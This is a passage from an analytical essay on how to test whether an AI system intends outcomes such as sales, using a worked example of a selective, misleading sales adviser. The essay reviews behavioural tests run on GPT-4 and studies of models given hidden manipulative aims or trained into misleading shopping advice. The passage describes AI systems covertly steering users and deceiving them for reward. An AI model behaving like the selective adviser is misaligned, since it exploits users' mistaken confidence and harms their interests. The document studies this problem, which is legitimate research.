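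The formal version also identifies which sales the AI intends. Suppose there are 100 readers, and everyone the balanced answer would persuade to buy would also buy after the selective one.

| Readers | After the balanced answer | After the selective answer | Does the adviser intend the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Buy | Buy | No |
| 40 | Do not buy | Buy | Yes |
| 30 | Do not buy | Do not buy | There is no purchase |

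If we guarantee that the middle 40 will buy, the balanced answer also produces 70 sales, so the condition holds, with both sides equal to 0.7. If we leave out even one of the 40, the balanced answer produces fewer than 70 sales. The adviser therefore intends exactly these 40 purchases.

If the 40 buy because the selective answer makes them too confident in the product, then guaranteeing that confidence would make the balanced answer just as profitable. So the adviser intends their overconfidence as a means of getting their money, just as a robot that sets out to fetch coffee intends to get the beans.

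Now suppose the adviser's reward depends only on accuracy. The balanced answer earns 0.9, and the selective one earns 0.6 because it gives a distorted picture. These rewards are the same whether or not the reader buys, so the adviser gives the balanced answer even if the sale is guaranteed or prevented. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its reward. This adviser therefore does not intend any sales, even if the balanced answer persuades 90 readers out of 100.

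That conclusion depends on how the developer measures accuracy. If customers rate the answers, and recent buyers give higher ratings, a sale raises the reward again. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company can also restore such a link by repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system in ways that increase profits, even if each round of training uses only short-term results.

### What the test leaves out

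The test captures an important part of using a person as an instrument. The selective adviser needs the reader's decision, and the mistake behind it, only to get the sale. But a system can satisfy the test without using anyone, because an honest seller who explains every drawback can still intend a sale.

The two differ in whether the sale, like Iago's plan, would fail if the 40 readers knew how the adviser had chosen its facts. The test also ignores how much power the adviser has. An answer that raised sales from 30 to 31 percent would pass, although so small an effect is far from the control over the act that German courts look for.

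The test is too narrow when applied to harm. Suppose the product injures five of the 40 buyers, and the adviser's internal estimates predict this. The adviser gains nothing from the injuries, so under the test it does not intend them, just as Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues deliberately cover only direct intent. They list but do not adopt a broader criterion from the researcher Hal Ashton, under which someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers. A definition that excluded those deaths would be a poor guide to murder. It would also exclude the death caused by an adviser that sold the carer a fatal dose to earn the commission.

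Some harmful influence involves no aim. Suppose an adviser has learned to write one-sided answers by imitating advertisements, and no reward depends on sales. It would write the same answers if the sale were guaranteed, so the sale is not its aim. The same 40 people still buy something they would have refused after a balanced answer.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that, for systems that may lack intentions, we could either ask whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence, or attribute the designer's intention to the system. Foreseeability fits the imitation of advertisements better, because the designer may not have wanted any sales. A designer who did reward sales may still not have intended the selective answers. She may have expected the system to sell by being helpful, which would make her careless but not deceptive.

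### Looking for aims in real models

Ward and colleagues also developed a version of the test that relies only on behaviour, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. When a user who feared a heart attack asked OpenAI's GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer aimed at getting him medical attention. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

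A third test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The remark probably alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm, but taken literally, the result means that the model had intended to teach him. A test of the sales adviser would have the same problem, because telling it that the reader has already paid also changes what a helpful answer would contain.

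Another problem is that the selective and balanced answers earn the same once the sale is certain, so the adviser might keep giving the selective one and its aim would go unnoticed. A penalty of 0.05 for selective answers would solve this. The adviser would still prefer the selective answer at first, by 0.65 to 0.30, but would switch once the 40 sales were guaranteed, because the balanced answer would then earn 0.70.

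More recent experiments mostly give a model a hidden aim and measure its effect on people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. It cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations. The paper adapts their manipulative model to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effects. Like the experiments by Sabour, Akbulut and their colleagues, this research shows what an adviser with a known aim can do, but not whether an ordinary commercial model has such an aim.

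The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied come closer, because they became more misleading through training, not instructions. To find out why, a developer could apply the same test to the training instead of the conversation, by retraining the model with a reward that did not depend on how customers responded. If the selective answers disappeared, the customers' responses had probably produced them. If they remained, the developer would have to look for another cause, perhaps in the text on which the model was first trained.
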